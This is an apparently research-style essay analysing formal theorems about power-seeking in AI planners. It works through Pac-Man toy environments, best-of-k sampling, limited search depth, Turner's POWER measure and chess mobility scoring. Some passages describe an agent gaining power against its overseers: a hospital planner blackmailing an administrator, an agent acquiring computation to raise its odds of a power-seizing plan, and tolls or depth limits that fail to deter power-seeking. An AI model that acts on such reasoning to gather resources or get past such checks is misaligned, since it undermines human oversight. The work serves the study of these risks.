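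Their example is a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and an astronomical number of functions give the right answer on all 992 and nonsense on the rest. Functions that also get most of the other problems right are such a tiny share of the total that standard mathematical software can't compute the share. If training picked a function at random from those that fit, the network would fail on new problems, but trained networks do generalise.

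Belrose and Pope cite experiments showing that the bad networks exist. Researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and no better than chance on others. These networks often had internal settings close to those that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training did not produce them. In their view, the mistake is to assume that possibilities are equally likely because nobody has a reason to favour one. A falling die can come to rest in any orientation, for example, but it almost never ends up balanced on a corner. They point out that the result of this assumption also depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

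The example with 20 plans shows that, for planners too, counting outcomes predicts the wrong behaviour if the planner samples in some other way. This objection applies to Bensinger's premise that trained systems resemble plans drawn by his random method. It doesn't refute his claim about the random plans themselves, since he says how he would draw them.

Defenders of counting arguments reply that we should weight the possibilities before counting them. One commenter on the essay points out that more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones. If we count parameter settings instead of functions, we should therefore expect networks to generalise, and the parallel with addition no longer discredits the method. Another commenter thinks that even a weighted count yields mostly goals we don't want.

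A third participant doubts this because of a video-game experiment. An agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although many strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. This is encouraging evidence about how training generalises, but collecting a coin is very different from the kind of task Bensinger has in mind.

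Belrose and Pope also describe a system that is almost exactly a best-of-k planner. A hospital asks a language model for N plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the hospital carries out the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that the system's behavior depends on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the classifier's scores. This is clearly right for small N, because choosing the best of N plans makes any given plan at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample from the language model.

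As N grows, the choice of plan depends less on what the language model tends to propose and more on the scores. Belrose and Pope expect that even then the system would find plans that exploit quirks in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery. A classifier trained on old cases has learned simple features that separate safe plans from risky ones, and a mention of cleaning matches the features of safe plans better than a mention of blackmail does. Belrose and Pope concede that a real system's internal search would probably be more complicated than a single round of random proposals, but they think the same reasoning would apply.

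This is a thought experiment, and its result depends on a scorer that predicts consequences poorly. The theorem's best-of-k planner ranks the plans it draws by their true expected utility. If the hospital's scorer could predict consequences that well, and judged plans only by their effect on lawsuits, it would rank the blackmail plan highly whenever blackmail would work. Better prediction would stop the system from overrating endless cleaning, but it would also remove Belrose and Pope's reason for expecting the blackmail plan to lose.

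## What power is worth to an agent that can examine only some of its options

A planner that often draws plans for gaining power will often end up with power, but this doesn't show how much it would give up for power. A Pac-Man who carries out the first plan he draws tends to survive, even if he has an incentive to die because death is his best outcome. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, going right earns him 2.5 on average, while going left to his death would earn him 10.

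Averaged over the six permutations of these utilities, the death side and the fruit side are each worth 5 to this Pac-Man, so having two fruits to choose from gives him no advantage. A perfect planner also gets an average of 5 from death, but it gets an average of 8.3 from the fruits because it picks the better one.

### Charging a toll for survival

We can tell a tendency from an incentive by penalizing Pac-Man for going right and increasing the penalty. We subtract the penalty from the utility of whichever fruit he reaches by going right. The table gives his average chance of survival over the six permutations.

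| Toll | One draw | Two draws | Perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.519 | 0.333 |
| 11 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0 |

With a toll of 6, the perfect planner goes right only when death is worth 0. With a toll of 11, it always chooses death because no fruit is worth enough to offset the toll. The planner that draws two plans responds less to the toll, since it can choose death only if one of those plans leads there. The planner that draws one plan accepts a toll of any size. A penalty for taking power would therefore do little to deter a planner that compares very few plans, even though such a planner has little reason to seek power.

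Whenever the utility-minimising agent in Turner and Tadepalli survives, it takes a fruit worth 0, even though death was worth 5 or 10. One could redescribe this agent as maximising the negative of its utility function, so that survival serves its goal. The one-draw planner can't be redescribed this way because it isn't pursuing any goal.

The literature doesn't always distinguish incentives to seek power from tendencies to seek it. In the abstract of his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that "power-seeking incentives" occur under a wide range of decision-making procedures. In the introduction, he calls the same results "tendencies", which is closer to what the theorems prove.

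### When the route to more power is a detour

Even a perfect planner can have good reason to turn down power, and it usually does in the small environment that Turner and colleagues built to separate POWER from optimality. A simple map reproduces their numbers and shows where they come from.

Pac-Man stands at a junction and cares about the long run, so his discount rate is very close to 1. One step northeast is a fork, from which he can step to the cherry or the apple and stay there. One step north is a ledge, where he can stay for good or carry on to the fork. Each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The ledge has a POWER of 3/4 because it gives him three places to settle, while the fork has a POWER of 2/3 because it gives him two.

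If the ledge has the highest reward of the three, which happens one time in three, he should go north. Otherwise one of the fruits is best and he should go northeast, because going north would make him spend a step on the ledge that he could have spent at the fruit.

An action that gives more POWER can be less likely to be optimal, because POWER is an average and so depends on how much reward is at stake as well as how often. Going north when a fruit is best loses Pac-Man part of one step's reward, while going northeast when the ledge is best loses him an average of 1/4 on every step forever. If he had to move before he learned what his rewards were, he should go north. But he already knows them, so most of the time going north would only make his route longer.

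A planner that samples takes the detour north more often. Three of the five complete plans on this map begin by going north. If Pac-Man draws one or two of the five uniformly, he goes north 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for a perfect planner. He ends up in the more powerful state because more plans lead there, even though most goals give him a reason to go the other way.

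### Measuring power by what the agent can find

POWER measures how well an agent could do with the best policy available, whether or not the agent could ever find that policy. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give odd results. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

Turner gave a more violent example in a short talk in June 2020, published under his forum name, TurnTrout. In it, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some bizarre sequence of twitches that would incapacitate anyone who saw it. If so, your average optimal value is still high, because the optimal policies start with the twitches and then pursue your goals. Turner preferred to measure power by how well your own way of learning and deciding would do across many goals.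 By that standard you have very little power, because the twitches aren't "cognitively accessible" to you.

An appendix to the 2021 paper turns this into a definition. Let pol be a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy that the agent would follow, which is roughly the best one it knows about. Then

POWER_pol(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) · V_pol(s′, γ)]

Here s′ is the state the agent moves to from s, and V_pol is the discounted reward its policy actually earns from s′. E averages over reward functions, the agent's choice of action, and the chance events that follow. When γ is 1, the formula uses the limit as γ approaches 1. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the formula reduces to ordinary POWER.

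The appendix applies this to an environment with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. At the start, half of them take the agent left and half right. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly find only the fifth end state on the right, so its POWER_pol there is 1/2, which is lower than on the left.

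The agent can also gain power without leaving its starting state. Its POWER_pol there is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. Turner and colleagues conclude that bounded agents gain power by improving their policies as well as by moving to better states.

The hard part is deciding which policies a given agent can find. When a listener at the 2020 talk raised this, Turner suggested giving the agent a limited history to learn from or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answers yet. The problem also matters for protecting human power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI agents pursue an aggregate measure of human power that accounts for people's bounded rationality. Without such an adjustment, an AI system could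 score well by giving people options they would never discover.

### More options than the agent can examine

A best-of-k planner gives us one definite answer to the question of what an agent can find. Suppose it arrives somewhere with m options, whose values are independent and uniform on the range 0 to 1. It examines k different options, where k is at most m, and takes the best. The chance that all k values are below x is xᵏ, so the expected value of the best one is

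∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

The expected value doesn't depend on m, the number of options. A planner that examines two options expects a value of 2/3 whether it has two available or two million.

| Options | Examines 2 | Examines 10 | Perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.999 |

If the planner can draw the same option twice, extra options help slightly because they make repeats less likely. With two draws from m options, the expected value is 2/3 − 1/(6m). This is 0.650 for ten options and stays below 2/3 however many are added.

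A perfect planner with ten options would accept up to a 9 percent risk of ending up with nothing in order to get 1,000 options. A planner that examines only ten different options shouldn't accept any risk, because it gains nothing from the other 990.

An agent that can examine only some of its options may still end up with more of them, even when it gains nothing from the extra ones. Suppose one door leads to ten options and another to 1,000, and the planner draws complete plans uniformly from all 1,010. On average over the possible values, it goes through the second door 99 percent of the time. If it instead worked out how well it would do behind each door before choosing one, it would be indifferent. Whether a bounded agent tends towards power can therefore depend on whether it samples whole plans or first works out what each situation is worth to it.

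Besides adding options, power often makes them better, and a bounded planner can benefit from that as much as a perfect planner. If a bigger budget raises the value of every option by 0.1, a planner that examines only two of them gains 0.1, the same as a perfect planner. Much of what people want money for is probably better options rather than more of them.

### When extra options do harm

Suppose an agent has a single option, worth 0.9, and somebody adds nine more worth 0.1 each. A perfect planner ignores the new ones. A planner that examines k of the ten finds the good one with probability k/10, so it expects

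0.9 · k/10 + 0.1 · (1 − k/10) = 0.1 + 0.08k

The planner's expected value is 0.18 with one draw and 0.5 with five. It reaches 0.9 only when k is 10 and the planner examines every option. If the planner can draw the same option twice, its expected value is about 0.62 with ten draws and stays below 0.9 however many it makes.

The new options needn't be bad for this to happen. Suppose the nine have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, so some may well exceed 0.9. A perfect planner now expects 0.935, a small gain over 0.9. A planner that examines two of the ten expects only 0.714, because it usually misses the option worth 0.9. It must examine at least seven of the ten for the additions to raise its expected value. If it examines fewer, it has an incentive to turn the new options down, and even to pay someone to remove them.

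Economists have often assumed the opposite. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied an individual who chooses a set of opportunities now and picks one item from it later. A person has a preference for flexibility if a set is always at least as good as any of its subsets. The union of two sets may also be strictly better than either. The economist Sadowski writes out the formula that Kreps derived for the value of a set A:

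V(A) = Σ π(s) · max uₛ(x), with the maximum over all x in A

Each s is a taste the person might turn out to have, π(s) is its weight, and uₛ gives the utilities for that taste. Say you are booking a restaurant for Friday and don't know whether you will want fish or meat. Both tastes are equally likely, and the dish you want will be worth 10 and the other one 4. A restaurant that serves only fish or only meat is worth 7 to you, and one that serves both is worth 10.

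This has the same form as POWER, with possible tastes in place of possible reward functions. It also has the same weakness, because the "max" assumes that you will read the entire menu on Friday. If you order the first dish you notice, the restaurant with both dishes is worth 7 again. Adding eight dishes that you would hate lowers its value to 1.4.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend the theory to agents that prefer commitment in some contingencies and so sometimes want the smaller set of options. Limited search is one possible reason for that preference.

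### Keeping the best plan found so far

The example with nine extra options assumes that the agent forgets the plan worth 0.9 that it already had, though it has no obvious reason to. If it keeps that plan and compares each new draw with it, it can never do worse than 0.9, so extra options can't hurt unless examining them uses time or other resources. The agent then evaluates the remembered plan with probability 1, and chance determines only which other plans it evaluates.

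In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that any agent in a complicated world has to plan in roughly this way. It can't aim for the best plan, he argues, because there usually isn't one. For example, suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery may still have a higher expected value than only delivering to the first. Delivering to the first and then recharging is better still, and adding more errands can keep improving the plan indefinitely.

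One could stop the additions by comparing only plans that cover everything the agent will ever do. Pollock calls these universal plans and thinks no real agent could construct one. An agent that considers just 300 yes-or-no properties of its situation would have to prepare for 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, while by one estimate the universe contains 10⁷⁸ elementary particles. The policies in Turner and colleagues' theorem are universal plans because they prescribe an action in every state.

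In place of optimality, Pollock proposes that the agent keep a master plan M, which combines all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out. It should make a change C whenever the change raises the expected value of the whole:

EV(M with C) > EV(M)

Pollock's agent acts on the best plans it has found by the time it has to act, and keeps looking for better ones. Unlike a satisficer, which settles for a good enough plan, it replaces a plan as soon as it finds a better one. If it examines 100 new plans a day for a decision that stays open, it will have compared 36,500 after a year, so a small daily sample doesn't limit its search for long.

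Pollock also thinks that constructing plans at random is unlikely to produce useful ones. He suggests working backwards from a goal by finding a condition that would make it achievable, adopting that condition as a subgoal, and repeating until the remaining conditions already hold. If he is right, a realistic planner doesn't draw plans uniformly. It may also find plans for gaining resources quite often, since working backwards from many goals leads to conditions such as having money or charged batteries.

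An agent that remembers its old plan keeps that plan's value, but it still has to spend time on the new options. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the fact that the world keeps changing while an agent deliberates. In their design, the agent's existing plans act as a filter, and an option that conflicts with them normally gets no further consideration. A separate mechanism can override the filter when an option looks important enough to consider anyway.

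They illustrate this with a robot called Rosie that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new picture tube to replace the one in a faulty display, but finds that someone has turned the contrast all the way down. Reconsidering is clearly worthwhile here, because turning the contrast up takes almost no effort. In another case, Rosie discovers that it could repair the old tube, weighs the pros and cons, and chooses the repair. The repair is slightly better than a replacement, but the deliberation took more time than the improvement was worth. In a third case, Rosie ignores a slightly different spare tube on site, which is right if comparing the two tubes would delay more important work.

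Bratman and colleagues argue that no filter can get every case right. If an agent deliberated only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well adopt the new option without deliberating. Making the filter less sensitive saves the agent time on trivial improvements but causes it to miss some large ones.

Many extra options add almost no deliberation for such an agent, because it never considers them. It can pass over opportunities to gain power in the same way. If seizing a resource conflicts with Rosie's existing plans, Rosie will pass up the chance unless the override mechanism responds to such opportunities. A designer could make the mechanism respond to dangers and cheap repairs but not to chances to expand the robot's influence. That wouldn't screen out a plan for gaining power that is compatible with Rosie's existing plans, because the filter lets such plans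 through.

### What one more draw is worth

While extra options may be worth nothing to a sampler, extra search is worth something as long as there are options left to examine. With uniform values, going from k draws to k + 1 adds

(k + 1)/(k + 2) − k/(k + 1) = 1/((k + 1)(k + 2))

The second draw adds 1/6 to the expected value of the best option found, the third adds 1/12 and the eleventh adds 1/132. For a planner that examines two options out of 1,000, two more draws raise the expected value from 0.667 to 0.8. A perfect planner with two options gains the same amount from having two more, but it gains nothing from more search because it already examines every option. So a bounded planner has a reason to seek computing power, time to think or a better source of proposals, and the theorems about optimal agents don't include this reason.

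An agent that keeps its best plan so far can work out the expected gain from another draw using that plan's value. If the plan is worth z, one more uniform draw between 0 and 1 adds (1 − z)²/2 on average, which is 0.125 when z is 0.5 and 0.005 when z is 0.9.

For comparison, I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent never does worse in expectation by making a free observation before it chooses, a result Janina Hosiasson had largely anticipated in 1931. The observation lets the agent pick the best act for each case instead of one act for all cases, and the average of those best values can't be lower than the average value of any single act. Suppose a ghost is equally likely to be in either of two corridors, and the empty corridor is worth 10 to Pac-Man and the other 0. He gets 5 on average if he chooses blind and 10 if he looks first.

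Good's result carries over to a best-of-k planner, provided the observation doesn't change which plans it draws. The planner can choose among the plans it has drawn at least as well with the information as without it. So free information never harms such a planner, although free options can. But the planner may be unable to use what it learns. If Pac-Man looks down both corridors and then draws just one plan, he still gets 5 on average.

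The philosophical note *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion false and examines the proof's assumptions, such as that the observation does not affect how well the available acts turn out. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes the traditional defence that apparent exceptions hide a drawback of learning. On this view, the agent just has to weigh that drawback against the benefit of a better choice.

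We can calculate how much a sampler with many options would gain from more efficient computation. If each draw reduces its payoff by 0.01 and it has to fix the number of draws in advance, it should make nine, for a net value of 0.81. If each draw reduces its payoff by only 0.001, it should make 31, for a net value of about 0.94. It would therefore give up as much as 0.13 for the more efficient computation. Money can buy computation, so this agent could have a use for money even if it has no use for more options.

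How long this incentive lasts depends on how the values of plans are distributed. If the values are uniformly distributed, it fades quickly, and after 31 draws the next one adds less than 0.001. Suppose instead that one plan in a million is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth at most 1. Each draw then adds about 0.001 through the chance of finding that one plan, and still adds about 0.0009 after 100,000 draws. An agent looking for a rare breakthrough therefore has reason to keep acquiring computation long after an agent with an everyday task would gain little from more.

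Relying on a small sample for safety is a problem if the agent can get more computation and use it to draw more plans. If one sampled plan in a million seizes power, an agent that goes from 100 draws to 100,000 raises the bound on its chance of carrying out such a plan from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The agent must first draw a plan to get more computation, but people rent extra servers all the time, so even a planner whose proposals imitate human ones will often draw one.

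## How far ahead the planner looks

An agent can use extra computation to look further ahead as well as to draw more plans. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how quickly the number of possibilities grows in chess. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and three moves by each side give about a billion. A 40-move game has 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

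A chess program has to stop most of its searches long before checkmate. It may examine every sequence of moves up to where it stops, so that it misses none of them through unlucky sampling. But the search doesn't cover what happens later, and the benefits of power often come late.

### A fork with one exit and ten

Suppose going left takes Pac-Man to a final state, where he stays. Going right takes him to a junction, from which he can step to any of ten other final states. The values of all 12 states are independent and come from the same distribution.

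If Pac-Man sees one step ahead, he compares the left-hand final state with the junction. Each is equally likely to be the better one, so he goes right half the time. If he sees two steps ahead and cares only about where he ends up, he compares 11 final states and goes right 10 times out of 11.

Turner and colleagues make a similar point about agents with a discount rate of 0, which choose the largest next reward. If the rewards of different states are independent and identically distributed, such an agent is equally likely to choose either side, even when one offers more options later. Their theorem about keeping options open rules out an equally strong tendency towards the side with fewer options only for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

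Now suppose that Pac-Man also collects a reward at every step and maximises his total over the next t steps. Let the values be uniform between 0 and 1. He goes right if the average reward per step is higher there. A uniform value falls below x with probability x, so his chance of going right equals the expected average on that side:

P(right) = (1/t) · 1/2 + ((t − 1)/t) · 10/11

The 1/2 is the junction's expected reward, and the 10/11 is the expected reward of the best of the ten final states.

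| Steps ahead | Chance of going right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 0.868 |
| 100 | 0.905 |
| No limit | 0.909 |

The tendency appears more slowly when the route to power is longer. Suppose Pac-Man has to pass through five cells, instead of one junction, before he can choose among the ten final states. He then goes right exactly half the time if he looks at most five steps ahead, 70 percent of the time if he looks ten ahead, and 87 percent if he looks 50 ahead.

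The route to power is often unpleasant too, like a degree that costs money for years before it raises a salary. If each of the five cells is worth 0, a Pac-Man who looks up to five steps ahead never goes right. At ten steps he goes right 45 percent of the time, and he needs to look at least 12 steps ahead to be more likely to go right than left. A short look-ahead can therefore make an agent avoid power that would serve most of its goals in the long run.

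### Discounting the future and failing to see it

In the first fork, an agent that sees everything but discounts later rewards behaves much like one with a short look-ahead. Its chance of going right follows the same formula, with 1 − γ in place of 1/t, so a discount rate of γ = 0.9 has the same effect as looking ten steps ahead.

This match does not hold for goals that reward very few states. Suppose one of the 12 states is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, which gives 12 possible goals in a single orbit. An agent with a discount rate of 0.01 goes right under 11 of them, because a heavily discounted reward is still better than none. A planner that looks one step ahead goes left if the left-hand state is worth 1 and right if the junction is. Under the other ten goals it has no preference, because both states it sees are worth 0. Limiting how far the planner looks therefore removes the tendency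 to go right, which heavy discounting does not do.

Turner draws the same distinction in a comment under the post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. His theorems concern discounting, but an agent might instead be able to plan only a certain number of steps ahead. He agrees with another commenter that gaining power is a good heuristic for such an agent. But the agent needs some way to apply that heuristic, since it can't foresee what the power will achieve.

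### Counting what lies within reach

A planner that looks t steps ahead and values only the last state it sees acts like a perfect planner in a world that ends after t steps. We can apply the counting argument to this shorter world if we count only the states that the planner can reach within t steps.

Turner and Tadepalli consider a planner for Montezuma's Revenge that cares only about the screen after 1,000 steps. They note that an exhaustive search to that depth would find its best plan. With five actions at each step, the search would cover about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences. A search of a few steps would be feasible, but it would end before the player could leave the first room, so the many screens outside could not affect the planner's choice.

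The side with the higher count can even change with depth. Suppose going left leads to a small room, with five alcoves one step further on, and going right leads down a long corridor to 100 alcoves. At a depth of two, Pac-Man compares the five alcoves with a single corridor cell and goes left five times in six. Once he can see all 105 alcoves, he goes right 95 percent of the time.

### Stopping value iteration early

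Value iteration, the algorithm in Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture about finite running times, is a good example of a planner that looks further ahead the longer it runs. It starts by giving every state s an estimated value V₀(s) of 0. In each round it replaces the estimates with

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = R(s) + γ · max E[Vᵢ(s′)]

where the maximum is over actions and E is the average over the next state s′. After one round, a state's estimate is its own reward. After two rounds, it also includes the best reward available one step later. After t rounds, it is the largest discounted reward that the agent can expect from t consecutive states, starting with s. An agent that then takes the action with the best expected estimate is maximising its reward over the next t steps. Stopping value iteration after t rounds therefore gives a planner of depth t.

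The conjecture concerns any sequence of decision rules p₁, p₂, p₃, … whose probabilities converge to those of a final rule p for each utility function. Suppose that, in every orbit, p favours B for at least n times as many utility functions as it favours A. The conjecture is that every rule after some time T does the same, under "rather mild conditions" that Turner and Tadepalli do not specify.

For the orbit of a single utility function, this is easy to prove if the final rule never gives A and B equal probabilities. A finite set of outcomes has finitely many permutations, and under each one the sequence eventually favours the same side as p and keeps doing so. Once this holds for every permutation, the counts for the sequence match those for p.

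Ties have to be excluded because every rule in a sequence can favour one option even when the limiting rule favours neither. For example, if the rule after t rounds chooses death with probability 1/2 + 1/(4t), that probability is above 1/2 after every round but converges to 1/2.

Pac-Man may have to look far ahead before going right is the better choice. Suppose the left-hand state of the first fork is worth 0.90 on every step, the best state on the right is worth 0.91, and the junction is worth 0. With no discounting, Pac-Man has to look 92 steps ahead for going right to give the higher total.

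A single T that works for every utility function is harder to guarantee, as the fork shows. Suppose the 12 states have utilities of −1, −100, −10,000 and so on, each 100 times worse than the one before, and Pac-Man looks between two and 100 steps ahead without discounting. One step at a bad junction can then outweigh everything he would gain afterwards. He goes left whenever the junction is worse than the left-hand state, which happens in half the permutations. He also goes left if the junction is the best state and the left-hand state is second, which happens in one in 132. In total, he goes left under 67 of every 132 permutations.

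With unlimited look-ahead, 10 in 11 of the same permutations would favour going right. At any finite depth, making each state worse than the last by a large enough factor produces the same small majority for going left. So for a single T to cover all goals, the "mild conditions" must rule out either goals this lopsided or environments like the fork.

Adding an intermediate cell on the left, so that Pac-Man must pass through one on either route, also solves the problem. We can then swap the two intermediate cells with each other, and the left-hand final state with one of the ten on the right. This turns every goal that makes him strictly prefer left into one that makes him strictly prefer right. At least as many permutations therefore favour right as left at every planning depth, though the ratio may be less than ten to one.

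### Where power lies in a maze

Which positions give an agent the most power also depends on how much it values future reward. Suppose an agent in a maze can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell, and each cell's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the discount rate is close to 0, a cell's POWER is the expected best reward among the cells the agent can occupy next. With m such cells, including the current one, that is m/(m + 1).

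| Position | Cells to choose from | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.667 |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.750 |
| Three-way junction | 4 | 0.800 |
| Crossroads | 5 | 0.833 |

A junction at the edge of the maze has as much POWER by this measure as a similar one in the middle.

For higher discount rates, a program can estimate POWER by sampling many reward functions, using value iteration to find the best policy for each, and averaging the results. These simulations reproduce the pattern in the table at a discount rate of 0.01. At 0.99, the cells with the most POWER lie close together near the centre of the maze. In one simulated maze, a cell near the centre is at most seven steps from any other cell. A junction further out offers as many immediate moves but is at least ten steps from the far corner, so it has less POWER for a far-sighted agent. The same shift from local junctions to a few central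 positions appears in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

The simulations show which cells rank highest, but the differences between them can be tiny, so the ranking alone doesn't imply that far-sighted agents would compete fiercely for a few central places. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount rate. At a rate of 0.99, neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01. As the rate approaches 1, all cells in a connected maze approach the same POWER, because the agent can walk to its favourite cell from anywhere and stay there.

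Irreversible choices matter more to far-sighted agents. A living Pac-Man who can still choose between two fruits has a POWER of 2/3, while a dead one has 1/2, and this gap remains however patient the agent is.

The simulated agents also follow optimal policies, so the experiments vary how heavily an agent weights later rewards, not how far ahead it can plan.

### Scoring the last position

A shallow planner that ignores everything beyond its search seems less likely to seek power, because it misses many of the later benefits of having it. But most practical planners estimate how good the last position they reach is, and that estimate can reward power directly.

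Value iteration contains such an estimate if its starting values are not 0. After t rounds, these values still affect the agent's choice with weight γᵗ, where γ is the discount rate. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the effect of random starting values disappears in the long run. With a discount rate of 0.99, however, their weight is still 0.90 after ten rounds, so a shallow planner depends heavily on them. It takes 459 rounds for the weight to fall below 0.01.

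Shannon's design for a chess program shows what a useful guess looks like. In its simplest version, the machine examines every variation to a fixed depth, assuming that the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the machine. It then gives each side points for what it has in the final position:

| Feature | Points for each |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
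| Pawn | 1 |
| Weakness in the placing of a pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move open to the side (its mobility) | 0.1 |

The score of the position is White's total minus Black's. Shannon offered the formula as an illustration and said the weights for pawn weaknesses and mobility were rough estimates. He had not yet run such a program.

Material and mobility are the chess equivalents of resources and options. In Shannon's scoring formula, ten extra legal moves are worth as much as a pawn. A machine that uses the formula and looks three moves ahead will try to win the opponent's queen even if its search finds no checkmate that would follow. Shannon wanted the score to capture advantages that would probably outlast the variations the machine could calculate.

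The same trick works at the fork if Pac-Man looks one step ahead and adds 0.1 to the value of a state for each move available there. The final state on the left has one available move (staying put), and the junction has ten. The junction's bonus is therefore 0.9 larger, so he goes left only if the left-hand state is worth at least 0.9 more than the junction before the bonuses are added. The table compares three versions of Pac-Man who care only about where they end up.

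| Planner | Chance of going right | Average value of final state |
|---|---|---|
| One step, no score for moves | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| One step, 0.1 per move | 0.995 | 0.909 |
| Perfect planner | 0.909 | 0.917 |

The score brings the one-step planner close to perfect results, which supports the idea that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can't plan far ahead. It also makes Pac-Man go to the junction more often than a perfect planner would. Limiting planning depth gives little protection against power-seeking if the designers compensate with a score like this.

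### Turing's laundry

Scoring positions by the number of options they offer can go wrong, because options are only a proxy for success. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater studied 78 decisive games between chess masters and found that the eventual winners had more legal moves on average, and that their lead in moves grew as the game went on (*Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, 1950). He suggested that a machine might play tolerably well if it dealt with immediate tactics and otherwise maximised its advantage in legal moves, or mobility. But he found that even mobility and material together did not predict the results of individual games very well.

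Slater presented this work at a London conference in September 1950. Alan Turing was not a scheduled speaker, according to Hodges in *Turing Sources*, but he responded at some length. In *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing each expressed reservations. Turing said that mobility might be a useful sign of who is ahead in normal play, but that it didn't follow that a player should try to maximise it. He compared that inference to studying the laundry of men in various positions and concluding that the way to get ahead in life is to send a large number of shirts to the wash every week.

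Slater replied that an advantage in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of a strategic advantage, so it is more than a by-product. The statistician I. J. Good took a middle position. He thought mobility might be enough to judge quiet positions, but that the machine also had to calculate forcing sequences such as checks and captures.

Pac-Man can make Turing's mistake at the fork. Suppose he can also wait at the junction, which gives the junction 11 available moves and a bonus of 1.1, compared with 0.1 for any final state. Since no state is worth more than 1, he always goes right to the junction and never leaves to use any of his options. He ends up with an average of 0.5, while a perfect planner could get more than 0.9.

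A chess program with Shannon's formula has some protection against this, because the king's 200 points outweigh everything else once its search reaches checkmate. Shannon expected the machine to sacrifice even a queen if its search showed that this led to checkmate or a gain in material. Until checkmate is within its search, the machine treats material and mobility as if they were valuable in themselves.

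This kind of power-seeking differs from the kind in the theorems. A planner that draws a single plan will accept any toll on the way to power, but one that scores options weighs the toll against them. In the original fork, where the junction's advantage is 0.9, Pac-Man is more likely to go right than left at any toll below 0.9. This holds whatever his goal, because the bonus stays in place when his utilities are permuted.

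The count of permutations therefore doesn't produce the tendency here. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is about rules based only on expected utility, so it covers neither this planner nor the designs that use a measure of power to choose the least powerful acceptable outcome. Designers could convert between the two by changing the sign of the mobility term. Shannon notes that changing the terms of the score or the depth of the search also changes how strongly the machine plays, so removing a useful term would probably make the agent less capable. A system that learned its score from past games might also restore the term by itself, since its data would contain the correlation Slater found.

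A shallow planner may still gain only modestly this way. In a maze, an agent that looks one step ahead and scores positions only by the number of available moves will walk from a corridor into an adjoining junction. It then stays there if every neighbouring cell offers fewer moves, even if a much better-placed junction lies a few steps away. It needs a deeper search, or a score that measures more than its immediate options, to reach that junction.
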